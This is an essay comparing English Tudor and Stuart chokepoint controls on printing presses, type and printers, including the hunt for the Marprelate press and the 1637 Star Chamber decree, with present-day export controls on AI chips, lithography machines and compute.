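# Controlling printing presses and controlling AI chips: chokepoint enforcement compared

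## What printers needed and what AI developers need

Chokepoint enforcement means policing an activity by controlling a step or input that it needs and that few people supply. From 1586 to 1695 English governments tried to control printed matter this way. They limited how many people could own presses and how many could cast type, and they relied on the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, to search the trade's premises. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States and several allies also restrict exports of the machines that make those chips.

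A chokepoint must be both necessary and hard for others to make. Printers could not work without ink, but anyone with linseed oil and lampblack could make it, so ink was never a chokepoint.

### Why police machines

Governments that restrict presses or chips do so to control the words in seditious books or the capabilities of dangerous AI models, which are hard to control directly. An author could write a pamphlet in any back room, and an official had to read it before he could judge it. By the time a forbidden book turned up on a stall, some buyers had already taken copies home. A lawful press was easier to control because it was heavy and stood at a known address, and its owner had a business to lose.

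*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same case for AI. It divides the technical inputs to a model into data, algorithms and compute, meaning the computing work or the hardware that does it. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also a file that its owner may publish or a thief may steal. Chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, are physical objects that have to be kept somewhere.

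This approach is blunt. A limit on presses restricted almanacs and schoolbooks as well as sedition. AI chips also have many users besides the companies building the most advanced models, which do not use most of the world's AI compute, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A control on large quantities of chips would also miss specialised models trained with little compute, which Sastry and colleagues concede could be dangerous.

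### Inside a hand-press printing house

The wooden press changed little throughout the period. Two upright timbers, the cheeks, held a crosspiece with a large screw through it. A compositor picked metal letters one at a time out of a shallow divided case, built them into pages and wedged the pages into an iron frame. One pressman dabbed the type with ink. Another folded a sheet of paper down over it, cranked the bed under the screw and pulled a bar, which drove a flat wooden plate (the platen) onto the sheet.

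Most parts of a printing press were easy to get. Randle Holme's seventeenth-century account of the trades, in the chapter *Printer; barber; felt-maker; hatter*, lists dozens of them, and nearly all are timber or ordinary ironwork. Holme names the smith, the joiner and the wet-glover, a leather worker, among the outside tradesmen on whom printers depended, and smiths and joiners worked in every town. Parliament evidently saw that this made presses hard to control, because the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* barred carpenters from making a press without first telling the Stationers' Company.

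To make type, a letter cutter first carved each character in relief on the end of a steel punch. A craftsman then struck the punch into copper to leave a hollow, the matrix. A caster fitted the matrix into a hand mould and poured in molten metal, and a dresser trimmed the result. People called all of these workers type founders or letter founders, though very few could do every step. English printers of the 1680s thought the best letters came from Holland.

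Printers also needed a great deal of type. A fount is a full set of letters in one size, and Holme lists ten sizes, from pearl, at 184 lines to the foot, up to great canon, at seventeen and a half. A small printing house in the 1680s might keep 500 pounds of long primer, a common text size, and 800 to 1,000 pounds of a larger one such as pica. But type lasted. The compositor sorted the letters back into their cases after each job, so a printer who already owned a fount could work for years without buying from a founder.

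Printers needed a continual supply of paper. English mills made little good white paper for most of this period, and merchants imported most of it, chiefly from France. The paper came from many different mills. Clerks, shopkeepers and households bought it too, so a state that rationed paper to stop pamphlets would also have restricted letters and account books.

Printers also needed workers. An apprentice served at least seven years before he could work for wages as a journeyman, and only a master printer could own a press and run a printing house. It is unclear how much of that time the craft required. *Moxon's Mechanick Exercises*, a printing manual of 1683, allowed that a good compositor strictly needed to be only a scholar in English. Speed and accuracy took practice, but the long apprenticeship also limited the number of qualified workers, which was in the masters' interest.

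Of the things printers needed, type came closest to being naturally scarce. Presses were scarce only to the extent that the law and the guild restricted them, and anyone willing to break the law could hire a joiner to build one.

### How developers make an AI model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by repeatedly running data through them. The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that do many calculations at once. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, divides their manufacture into design, fabrication and packaging.

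A few companies design the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and for about half of the roughly 20 million chips that the five largest designers had shipped by then. The other four are Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

Most chip designers own no factory and send their plans to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Export controls cut it off from TSMC, so it builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the contract chip-making market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC.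 That market includes old and simple chips, so the figure understates TSMC's share of advanced ones. However, Intel and Samsung both brought the newest generation of chips, called 2-nanometre, to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those chips were processors for laptops and phones, and neither company has yet taken much of the AI business.

To print circuits on silicon, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project a pattern onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, count more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers behind the company, which puts the machine far beyond what a joiner could build. ASML (2026) reported selling 86 new lithography systems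 in the second quarter of 2026, a total that includes both EUV and older types. The headline of Jo (2026) is *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Low and colleagues would use the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will have commercial-scale EUV machines.

A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their rounded shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares can shift quickly even when the suppliers stay the same. Memory is also the costliest part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% to 63% over 2024 and 2025.

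Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does most of this too. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor output. Restricting high-bandwidth memory or packaging would therefore affect almost only AI, while restricting advanced fabrication would mostly affect phones and ordinary computers.

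Someone then has to link thousands of AI chips with fast networks to form a training cluster, so that they can train one model together. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 AI data centres had a total power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Lack of a grid connection can hold up a project, but so many companies generate electricity that power is more a bottleneck than a chokepoint. Ownership of the chips is fairly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

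Law has done much less to make AI chip suppliers scarce than it did to make printing houses scarce. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, but no law made it so. The scarce suppliers are also spread over several countries. The English state could send searchers to a London printer, but the US government needs the Dutch government's cooperation, or some way to press for it, to keep an ASML machine out of China.

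Training a model fixes its weights and is the most compute-intensive part of development. Running the model means using those weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Serving millions of users takes large data centres, but a single copy needs relatively little compute, and Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to find every computer that hosts one. This is one of their two reasons for wanting oversight of development as well as use. The other is that a model may pose risks out of proportion to the scale or sensitivity of the task its users give it. If someone used a model to design a new pathogen, for example, the design could spread widely.

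AI chips have no exact counterpart in printing. Printers needed a press to make every copy of a book, but readers could use the book without one. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but running it requires a chip. Seizing a press therefore stopped further copies of a pamphlet, whereas withholding a training cluster may stop a developer from training its next model but doesn't prevent people from copying the previous one.

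### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on four properties that make it a better point of control for governments than data, algorithms or people: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. Presses, type and paper have these properties to a lesser and uneven degree.

An input is detectable if outsiders can find it. Data centres that train leading models can cover several football fields and need cooling, permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. They add that an owner might put one underground, and that spotting a building does not reveal which model is inside it. A press took up about seven feet square of floor, wanted good light, and needed bracing against the ceiling and walls, so it was awkward to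 hide in a garret but could be hidden in a country house. Type was heavy, but a pamphlet needed only a modest quantity, and paper was too common to reveal a printer.

AI chips and printing presses are both excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. The holder of a chip can disconnect a user, and a master printer could lock the door. Computing time that one customer is using is unavailable to another, just as a press could print only one job at a time. But someone locked out of a print shop could have another press built or buy a used fount of type, whereas someone shut out of every source of AI chips cannot commission one locally.

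Chips are also quantifiable, meaning that they have measurable specifications, such as operations per second and the speed of the links between them. Officials could also count presses, weigh type and tally paper by the ream. Presses were fairly uniform, so a count gave a rough ceiling on how many sheets a printing house could produce, but no indication of what was printed on them. Compute is somewhat more informative because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, although Sastry and colleagues note that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised.

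Any competent joiner and smith could supply a press, and paper came from many mills, so neither supply chain was concentrated. The supply of type was more or less concentrated, because there were few founders and the craft was hard to learn. But Dutch foundries lay outside English jurisdiction, which is presumably why the 1662 Act also required importers of type to notify the Stationers' Company.

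### Permission to print, to own a press, to export a chip

English law distinguished between permission to print a text and permission to own a press, though histories of press control often treat the two as one. A book licence was official approval of one text before printing. A 1637 decree from Star Chamber, the royal court that regulated printing, forbade printing anything without such a licence and an entry in the Stationers' Company's register, according to the reference site History of Information. Permission to own a press applied to a person and his equipment. A master printer who lawfully owned his press still broke the law if he printed an unlicensed sermon on it, and having a sermon licensed did not give its author the right to set up a press.

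An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item, such as an AI chip, to a foreign buyer. It is closer to the English permission to own a press than to the book licence, because it controls who gets hardware and the official who grants it does not inspect a model. Strictly speaking, only the book licence was censorship, and the equipment rules existed to make it enforceable. Unlike both English permissions, an export licence applies to the seller, at a border. Once the chip has arrived, the licence gives the exporting government no direct control over what the buyer trains, except through any conditions attached to the sale.

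### Press history as a guide to AI rules

Sastry and colleagues draw their extended analogy from uranium. The main attempt to draw lessons for AI from English press law is Cinar's *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), a legal history from the arrival of printing in the 1470s to the Statute of Anne, the copyright act of 1710. Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, finds four characteristics of regulation in this period. Regulators supported the new technology until it threatened their interests. Rules came out of dealings between interest groups, above all the alliance between the state and the Stationers' Company. Once such an alliance had formed, correcting it took a disruptive shock from outside. Influence over the rules depended on economic power.

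Cinar concludes from these that influencing regulation took both money and a direct stake in the technology, and that involving a wider range of groups was crucial to preventing monopoly and censorship. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) quotes Cinar applying these insights to the present, saying that large technology companies shape AI rules much as economic power shaped press regulation.

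The four characteristics and the two insights concern who wrote the rules and who gained, not chokepoints, and they would hold even if the state had never counted a press. They do bear on chokepoint enforcement in one respect, since the Stationers' Company both enforced the rules and benefited from them, and a control that enriches its enforcer is likely to outlive its original purpose. Cinar offers history as a "heuristic lens" and proposes no prescriptions for AI, whose scale and speed Cinar thinks have no direct historical parallel. Cinar also sets aside how efficiently or consistently officials carried out the laws. That is the most important question for anyone weighing chip controls, and answering it means looking at the searches, the seizures and the presses that escaped seizure.

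## The 1586 decree and the hunt for the Marprelate press

### Twenty-three printing houses

In May 1583 London had 23 printing houses with 53 presses, according to Harvey (2005) in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*. The number of houses is fairly reliable. *St. Paul's Cathedral and Early Literary Association* notes that Christopher Barker, the Queen's Printer, had reported 22 the year before. *List headed 'Presses in 1583'*, a sheet from the 1920s or 1930s at Trinity College, Cambridge, has 23 entries, though its compiler may have worked from the same return.

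Although the city had only 53 presses, Barker told Lord Burghley, Elizabeth I's treasurer, that there were more printers than the trade could support and that some barely made a living. The Crown was partly responsible, because Elizabeth had granted about a dozen people patents, which were exclusive rights to print whole classes of book such as Bibles, law books and almanacs. Six patentees who were also printers owned 38% of the presses. One printer without a patent complained that almost nothing remained for the others except ballads and toys.

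Some of them printed the patented books anyway. Their leader, John Wolfe, held that anyone could print any lawful book whatever the Queen commanded, and went to prison for it in 1582 (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*). The Stationers' Company then admitted Wolfe and gave him a share in one of the patents he had been infringing. He later helped the Company search for secret presses.

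In May 1586 the patentees, who wanted fewer competitors, appealed to the government's desire for fewer seditious books. They argued in a petition to the Privy Council that heresy and treason would spread if anyone could print, whereas "if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". Star Chamber issued its decree seven weeks later.

### What the decree required

Everyone who owned a press had ten days to report it to the Stationers' Company, or they would lose it and spend a year in prison. The decree allowed presses only in London and its suburbs, except for one at Oxford and one at Cambridge. *Proclamation against Erroneous Books*, a collection of documents, reproduces the decree's ban on presses in any "secret or obscure corner". Owners had to put their presses where the Company's wardens could inspect them.

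Nobody could set up a new press until the "excessiue multitude" of printers had fallen to a number that the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought right. Deazley reads the decree as also idling any press set up in the previous six months. Harvey thinks those presses could carry on, but Deazley's reading fits the wording and purpose of the clause better. When the bishops wanted another master printer, the Company would choose a candidate and present him to the High Commission, the main church court, for approval. Limits on apprentices, from one to three for most members, slowed the supply of trained men.

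The 1586 decree set no target number, and limits on type founders came only in 1637, according to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008).

The wardens, or any two men they appointed, could enter a house or workshop and seize a press and type used illegally. Harvey finds no requirement for a warrant. The wardens then had the equipment melted, sawn up or battered at a smith's forge, and returned the scrap to its owner within three months.

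Every text still needed a book licence, and the decree seems to have had some effect on this. In 1585, only 16% of the entries in the Company's register carried official approval. In the year after the decree 47% did, and the share rose further after Archbishop Whitgift appointed a panel of twelve licensers in 1588. The improvement faded, and by 1596 only about 15% of all printed books had been both registered and approved. These figures mostly describe printers who were willing to bring their books to the Company's hall.

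### A printer without a press

Robert Waldegrave was a London printer who specialised in the works of Puritans, Protestants who wanted to reform the Church of England further. In April 1588 he printed *Diotrephes*, a dialogue against the bishops by the minister John Udall. By the middle of May the authorities had seized his press and defaced it, along with most of his type. *An Introductory Sketch to the Martin Marprelate Controversy* (Arber, 1879) collects the depositions and state papers that record most of what happened next.

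Waldegrave saved a box of small roman and italic type by hiding it under his cloak. He took it to the London house of Elizabeth Crane, a Puritan widow, where it stayed for up to three months. He now had no press, but John Penry, a Welsh preacher whose treatise the High Commission had suppressed, had one and wanted a printer.

By midsummer the two men were at work in Crane's country house at East Molesey, near Kingston upon Thames. Waldegrave printed another book by Udall there, *A Demonstration of Discipline*, and in October the *Epistle*, the first tract under the name of Martin Marprelate. It ridiculed the bishops like a stage comedian, and people bought it. Crane's servant Nicholas Tomkins said that a copy cost ninepence, and that he could have bought the whole stock at sixpence each and made 20 marks. At threepence profit a copy, that implies a stock of about 1,070.

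On 14 November 1588 Burghley and the Lord Chancellor passed on the Queen's order to Whitgift to find the authors, printers and distributors. By then the press had left East Molesey. The depositions give this itinerary:

| Place and host | Dates | Printed there |
|---|---|---|
| East Molesey, Surrey: Elizabeth Crane | Midsummer to about 1 November 1588 | *Demonstration of Discipline*, *Epistle* |
| Fawsley Hall, Northamptonshire: Sir Richard Knightley | November 1588 to early January 1589 | *Epitome* |
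| A farmhouse at Norton, Northamptonshire: Knightley | A fortnight in January 1589 | Nothing |
| White Friars, Coventry: John Hales | From late January 1589 | *Mineral Conclusions*, Penry's *Supplication to the Parliament*, *Hay Any Work for Cooper* |
| Wolston Priory, Warwickshire: Roger Wigston and his wife | Until late July 1589 | *Martin Junior*, *Martin Senior* |
| Newton Lane, near Manchester | August 1589 | Part of *More Work for the Cooper* |

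### From Surrey to Manchester

Penry moved the press from East Molesey because he feared people knew it was there. A farmer named Jeffs carted it to Fawsley for 50 shillings. History Today's *The Hunt for Martin Marprelate* lists the load as two barrels of ink, a case of type, twelve reams of paper and the parts of a press. The housekeeper, Lawrence Jackson, let the press in because Penry showed him Sir Richard Knightley's ring. He put it in the nursery and gave Penry the key. A day or two later Waldegrave arrived under a false name and said he had come to sort Knightley's title deeds, which gave him a good excuse to shut himself in a room full of paper.

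The secret did not last. A maid talked, and the minister of Fawsley found a press and freshly printed sheets in the room of Waldegrave's assistant when he visited him during an illness. The minister took a copy to Knightley rather than to a bishop. Even a local church official was telling people that the press was there. Henry Sharpe, a Northampton bookbinder who stitched many of the tracts, asked Knightley whether he was afraid of a search. Knightley, a member of Parliament who had twice been sheriff of the county, replied that "ye Knaves durst not search my House". The decree allowed searchers into any house, but nobody seems to have tried to search his.

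Knightley got rid of the press because of the gossip. His servant Stephen Gifford drove it to Norton and then to Coventry, where Knightley's relation Hales had an empty house well away from the neighbours. Gifford later told Sharpe how frightened he had been that the cart would get stuck in a ditch.

On 13 February 1589 the Queen issued a proclamation ordering her subjects to hand in the tracts and promising immunity to anyone who informed within a month. Two days later Tomkins, under examination, hinted that the *Epistle* came from Northamptonshire. It did not, but the next tract did. By then Waldegrave was working in Coventry, where he printed about 1,000 copies of the *Supplication* and at least 900 of *Hay Any Work*.

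Waldegrave gave up in Easter week. He told Sharpe that the "mill", their code for the press, was no longer going. He said that the preachers he had consulted disliked the tracts and that he wanted to print another book. He looked pale, and explained that one of Hales's men had worked him so hard that he had lived as if in prison, often without a hot meal. He left for La Rochelle in France, taking the black-letter type he had used for the first four Marprelate tracts.

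Penry still had the press, but nobody to work it. He asked Sharpe, who refused. Eventually he hired John Hodgkins, who brought a compositor, Valentine Simmes, and another workman, Arthur Tomlyn. The loss of one skilled man had held up the tracts for four months, from *Hay Any Work* in March to *Martin Junior* on 22 July, longer than any search had.

Wigston's wife had fetched the press to Wolston in her own wagon. She asked her husband to ignore some work she wanted done in the house, and Hodgkins passed as an embroiderer so the servants would not ask questions. The conspirators also took care over the manuscripts. While walking with Penry, Hodgkins found the text of *Martin Junior* on a path near the house of Job Throckmorton, a Warwickshire squire. He thought somebody had left it there for him to find.

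After *Martin Senior*, Hodgkins refused to stay at Wolston, partly because he disliked Penry's press. He had already sent another press north by carrier, with two boxes of type and a barrel of ink. He and his men set it up in Newton Lane and had printed about six quires, roughly 150 sheets, on one side when the Earl of Derby caught them in August 1589. Harvey attributes the arrest to misadventure. If he is right, the inspections and registers of 1586 contributed little to it.

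### What gave the press away

The captured type was the best physical evidence the government had. Whitgift wrote to Burghley on 24 August that it had been used to print *Martin Junior* and *Martin Senior*. A government summary of 22 September traced it back to the *Demonstration of Discipline* of 1588 and added that printers knew it to be Waldegrave's. It was the type he had carried away under his cloak. Founders could sell the same design to several customers, so the printers presumably identified Waldegrave's type by its particular mixture of letters and the damaged ones.

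Investigators could use type to link a tract to a printer, but not to locate him. Waldegrave had been the obvious suspect for months, and knowing his type did not help anyone find him in Coventry. Sharpe had warned Penry that using the type again would give Martin away, but Penry dismissed the warning. After the arrests, Penry saw an advantage in the reuse, because the printers could claim to have produced the earlier tracts near Manchester too, which would protect the Wigstons. Still, every page of a tract showed the type used to print it, whereas an AI model shows no comparable mark of the chips that trained it, so a search for smuggled chips has to start with other evidence.

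Because the press was heavy, every move required a cart, a driver and somebody to unload it. Jeffs noticed small pieces of lead or iron in the load from East Molesey, and Penry told him that they were letters. Jeffs, Jackson, Gifford and the carrier who took Hodgkins's equipment north all eventually told the authorities what they had moved. Their evidence helped the authorities reconstruct the route more than it helped them find the press while it was working.

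A wooden press also creaks and thumps, which helps explain why the printers chose back rooms in large houses. Such households could feed and hide workmen for weeks. Knightley gave his livery to Humphrey Newman, the London cobbler who distributed most of the tracts. Sharpe thought this was to make Newman less likely to be stopped.

The paper supply gave the authorities little evidence to follow. According to one report, a spur-maker near Smithfield in London sent the paper down with other supplies. Penry paid Hodgkins £5 for printing the two July tracts and, by Sharpe's account, the rate was seven shillings a ream. At that rate, £5 covered about fourteen reams, or some 7,000 sheets, too little for any official to notice.

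The people who knew about the press were a greater danger to it than its supplies were, but most of them sympathised with Penry, worked for his hosts or had something to lose by talking. A bailiff arrested Sharpe at Wolston, and he made his long statement on 15 October 1589, two months after the capture.

### Who paid for it

Commissioners examined Simmes and Tomlyn under torture. Friends of the National Libraries' *Manuscript record of the examination of Valentine Symmes and Arthur Tamlin* describes a record that Simmes signed on every page while Tomlyn made only a mark. The Friends take the mark as a sign of the torture, though Tomlyn may have been unable to write. Hodgkins went to the Tower of London.

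A court sentenced Udall to death in 1591. The government spared him, but he died in prison at the end of 1592. Penry remained free until 1593, when the authorities hanged him with a few hours' notice. Hales, who had done little more than lend a house, was fined £1,500 and settled for £500. Star Chamber fined Knightley too, but he represented his county in Parliament again within ten years.

Waldegrave and Throckmorton fared better. Waldegrave had printed four of the tracts, and by 1590 he was the King's printer in Edinburgh. Harvey considers the author's identity unsolved, but most scholars now favour Throckmorton, who avoided serious punishment. According to a later story, Throckmorton hid in his privy, which his household called "Scotland", while a simple-minded servant told a royal messenger that he had just gone to Scotland.

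Simmes went back to printing, but in 1595 the authorities caught him printing a Latin grammar, seized his press and melted his type, according to Digital Renaissance Editions' *Valentine Simmes, Printer*. The grammar was one of the patented books, so a penalty the Stationers had justified as a defence against sedition was used to protect a monopoly on a schoolbook. Simmes recovered from this too and printed more than twenty plays.

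### Did the decree work?

Harvey treats the Marprelate affair as proof that the decree was ineffective, and it plainly failed to prevent illegal printing. The government took nine months from Burghley's letter to catch the printers, who by then had issued six Marprelate tracts and at least two other forbidden books, several in runs of 700 to 1,000 copies. The seizure of 1588 may have made Waldegrave harder to watch, since it drove him from a known address in London to a series of country houses.

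The argument for the decree is that it made illegal printing slow and expensive. A press in Northamptonshire was illegal whatever it printed, so its owners had to hide it, move it and find men willing to risk prison. Arresting those men disrupted the printing more than seizing their equipment did. On the way to London as a prisoner, Hodgkins told Simmes that there was still a press at Wolston and more type at a merchant's house in London. Only one more tract appeared, the seventh, in about September 1589.

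Harvey also concludes that control depended on keeping the trade in one place. The printers in London's twenty-three printing houses could watch one another, but Fawsley had no rival printer to complain. Historians can't easily judge how often other secret presses escaped, because they tend to know most about the ones the authorities caught.

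## The 1637 decree: twenty printers and four type founders

Star Chamber did not limit the number of printers in 1586, but the Stationers' Company later did. In May 1615, after master printers complained that too many presses were at work, the Company's court ordered that only nineteen men besides the royal patentees could print in London, according to Plomer's *A Short History of English Printing, 1476-1898* (1900). The three patentees brought the total to 22 printers. Barker had reported 22 printing houses in 1582, so the trade had not grown in a generation, at least officially.

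Limiting the number of printers did not stop the permitted ones from printing forbidden books. They could also split a book among several printing houses so that none had the whole text. In 1626 the authorities examined a bookseller about a suspect history of Henry III, and he said that John Okes had printed five of its sheets and the partners Bernard Alsop and Thomas Fawcett a sixth. Okes's father Nicholas, also a printer, said he had been in prison at the time and had not known what his son was doing. In 1629 another bookseller, Michael Sparke, told his examiners that the decree of 1586 was contrary to Magna Carta.

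Sparke later published *Histrio-Mastix* (1632), the barrister William Prynne's attack on stage plays. Star Chamber took one passage as an insult to the Queen, fined Prynne £1,000 and had his ears cropped. He kept writing in prison. On 30 June 1637, he lost the rest of his ears and had his cheeks branded as punishment for another tract.

Star Chamber issued its new decree on printing eleven days later. Plomer doubts that any one tract caused it, and Clegg (2009), in *The printers and press control in the 1630s*, notes that historians still dispute the decree's origin and purpose. Clegg puts more weight on changes within the Stationers' Company, and on the arrival of printed news, than on outsiders challenging the Company's monopoly.

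### Twenty names

*The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* (Rushworth) prints all 33 articles of the decree. Article 15 allowed twenty master printers and named them, from Felix Kingston to Marmaduke Parsons. When one of them died or lost his place, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London was to choose a successor with six other members of the High Commission. The King's printers and the university printers did not count towards the twenty. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) calls the number "supposedly exact".

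Because the decree named people, the government could also use it to punish printers for past offences. According to Plomer, four of the previous decade's chief offenders, including Nicholas Okes, petitioned Archbishop Laud for a place and did not get one. But Alsop, who had helped print the book on Henry III, kept his place.

Under article 16, each of the twenty master printers had ten days to give a bond of £300, backed by sureties, that he would print nothing without a book licence. In the mid-1620s a buyer had paid £165 for all the presses, type, woodcut letters and ornaments of the late Thomas Snodham's London printing house. A printer who broke his bond stood to lose nearly twice that, whether or not the searchers ever reached his press.

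Article 17 limited each master printer to two presses, or three if he had been Master or Upper Warden of the Stationers' Company. Two presses each gave the twenty printers 40, and Kingston, who was Master in 1637, certainly qualified for a third, so the legal maximum was at least 41. It was probably not much more than 45. It could not in practice have reached 60, or three presses each, because booksellers also held these offices and some men held them more than once. Bonham Norton, for example, was Master three times.

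London had 53 presses in 1583. That count included the patentees, while the 1637 limit excluded the King's printers, so the two figures do not cover quite the same group. Even so, Star Chamber evidently wanted a trade no larger than the one Elizabeth's officials had thought too large. The article also required the Company to report how many presses each master had so that the bishops could suppress the extra ones, which suggests that some masters were over the limit. The bishops could temporarily allow more presses on some "great and special Occasion for the Publick".

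### Landlords, joiners and journeymen

Article 13 applied to landlords as well as printers. Nobody could set up a press, or let a house, vault, cellar or other room for printing, without first telling the Company's master and wardens. John Hales had earlier paid a £500 fine for lending the Marprelate printers an empty house in Coventry, but the 1637 decree made it an offence merely to let a room for printing without reporting it.

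Article 14 extended the controls to suppliers. A joiner or carpenter could not make a press, a smith could not forge its ironwork and a founder could not cast type until he had told the wardens who the customer was. Anyone who imported or bought type had to tell them too. Suppliers did not need permission, as printers did, but their notices would have let the wardens check customers against the twenty names and spot orders from anyone else.

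The decree was hardest to enforce against joiners, because the wardens could not know every man in England who could build a wooden frame. A joiner in Northampton who made a press for a gentleman had little reason to report it to London, and the gentleman had a strong motive to pay him to keep quiet.

Article 20 dealt with workers. According to the decree, much of the "secret Printing in Corners" happened because journeymen could not find regular work. This was a sensible diagnosis, since the Marprelate press had stood idle for months because Penry had nobody to work it, and a trade with twenty masters and a steady supply of apprentices was bound to produce trained men with no prospect of a press of their own. An unemployed journeyman could now go to the wardens, who had to walk round with him and offer his services, first to his old master and then to others. Every master printer had to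 take one such man, even if he did not need the help.

Article 21 made prison the penalty for wardens who refused to help and for journeymen who refused the work. The decree did not give journeymen permission to become masters, which many of them presumably wanted.

The decree's harshest penalty was for unauthorised printers. Under article 24, anyone who set up a press, worked at one or set type for one without being a permitted printer would stand in the pillory and be whipped through the City of London. A permitted printer who had more presses than allowed lost only the right to own any.

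Article 25 let the wardens, or two master printers chosen by the Archbishop or the Bishop, search any house or shop whenever they thought fit. They could look at whatever was on the press and demand to see its book licence. If there was none, they could seize the sheets and arrest the printers. Article 26 also let them seize any book they merely suspected of attacking the Church or the state. These powers made the limit on printers useful to the censor, because a few searchers could check the work in progress at all forty-odd presses, which were at known addresses, within days.

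Much of the rest of the decree concerned books. Article 18 required a new licence even for reprinted books. Article 8 made printers put their own names and the authors' names on everything they printed, and article 32 allowed imported books to be landed only at London. The Stationers also gained commercially. According to one scholar whom Deazley quotes, all but two of the decree's provisions served the monopolies of the London trade.

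### Type and paper

Type was harder to make than a press, yet English law did not regulate type founders until 1637. One reason is that printers had once cast their own type. *The Star Chamber Founders, and the London Polyglot* (2011), a chapter on the early history of the craft, infers that most of them stopped between the decrees of 1586 and 1637. Until then, controlling type would have meant controlling the same people who owned the presses.

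The Stationers' Company began regulating type founders before the Crown did. In 1597 it made the founder Benjamin Sympson sign a £40 bond not to cast or deliver any type without first telling the master and wardens. By 1622 there were several founders, and the Company bound them to give notice before delivering any fount of new letters. Article 14 turned this private arrangement into law.

Article 27 allowed only four founders to cast type: John Grismand, Thomas Wright, Arthur Nicholls and Alexander Fifield. Each could keep two apprentices. Article 30 barred untrained labour from the foundry, except for one boy to break off the knots of metal that hung from newly cast letters.

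The work from twenty printers could barely support four type founders. Nicholls told Laud that he needed nine months to cut the punches and matrices for one fount, six weeks to cast it and about two months for trials. The printers then paid him what they liked. He said he had earned no more than £48 from the craft in four years, and he asked to become a master printer instead. Plomer concludes from his complaint that four founders were quite enough, and that English printers probably bought most of their type abroad.

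If that is right, the limit on founders restricted very little. The rule requiring notice of imported type was the important control, and it depended on customs officers and merchants. The limit also did not affect the tons of type already in printers' cases, some of it decades old.

None of these articles mentions paper, which had too many makers and too many ordinary buyers to be a useful point of control. Illegal printing also used little of it. A pamphlet of eight quarto pages fits on one sheet, so a thousand copies took two reams, as much as a shopkeeper might buy for his accounts. Customs officers collected duty on imported paper by the 1650s, so the state could learn roughly how much was arriving, but it could not trace a ream from the dock to a particular press.

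Seizing paper also achieved less than seizing a press, because a printer who lost his press could not work until he had replaced it. If he lost two reams of paper, he lost one job and could buy more paper the next morning.

### How the controls failed

The decree may never have worked well. According to Plomer, Richard Oulton and John Okes printed many of the plays published between 1638 and 1640, but neither was among the twenty. They may have filled vacancies, though it would be odd if Laud had given one to the son of a man he had just excluded.

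The Long Parliament met in November 1640, and many of its members regarded Laud and his courts as enemies. By March 1641 the Stationers were complaining to the House of Lords about a flood of unlicensed pamphlets. One searcher said he had found at least 100 in one house. Mendle's notes on this investigation show who was printing them. A bookseller confessed that Thomas Harper had printed the charges against one of the King's ministers. John Dawson admitted printing orders for a Commons committee, and searchers found copies of a Scottish declaration in John Beale's house. Alsop was also in trouble again.

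All four of these men were on the list of twenty. The pamphlets of early 1641 came at least partly from lawful presses whose owners had given £300 bonds. The government still knew where these presses were, but the owners no longer feared it.

In July 1641 Parliament abolished both Star Chamber and the High Commission. Almost every part of the 1637 decree depended on one or the other. The courts set the punishments, the printers had given their bonds in the High Commission, and nobody could fill a vacancy among the twenty printers or the four type founders without six of the Commission's members. The Stationers still had their charter, but their searches no longer frightened people. In October 1641 they petitioned the Lords, saying that the operators of a secret press in Holborn were openly challenging their right to search. They based that right on long custom and an order the Lords had made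 in March, without mentioning the Crown or Star Chamber.

Meanwhile the number of titles rose steeply. Far Outliers (2023), a blog quoting a history of the period, gives just over 600 surviving titles a year for the 1630s. *The end of censorship* (Clegg, 2009) cites slightly different figures for the following years from a catalogue of early English printing. *The printing explosion 1640-1660* (Hill) uses the purchases of George Thomason, a London bookseller who tried to buy a copy of everything.

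| Year | Titles, Far Outliers | Titles, Clegg | Thomason's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1640 | 848 | – | 22 |
| 1641 | 2,042 | 2,177 | 721 |
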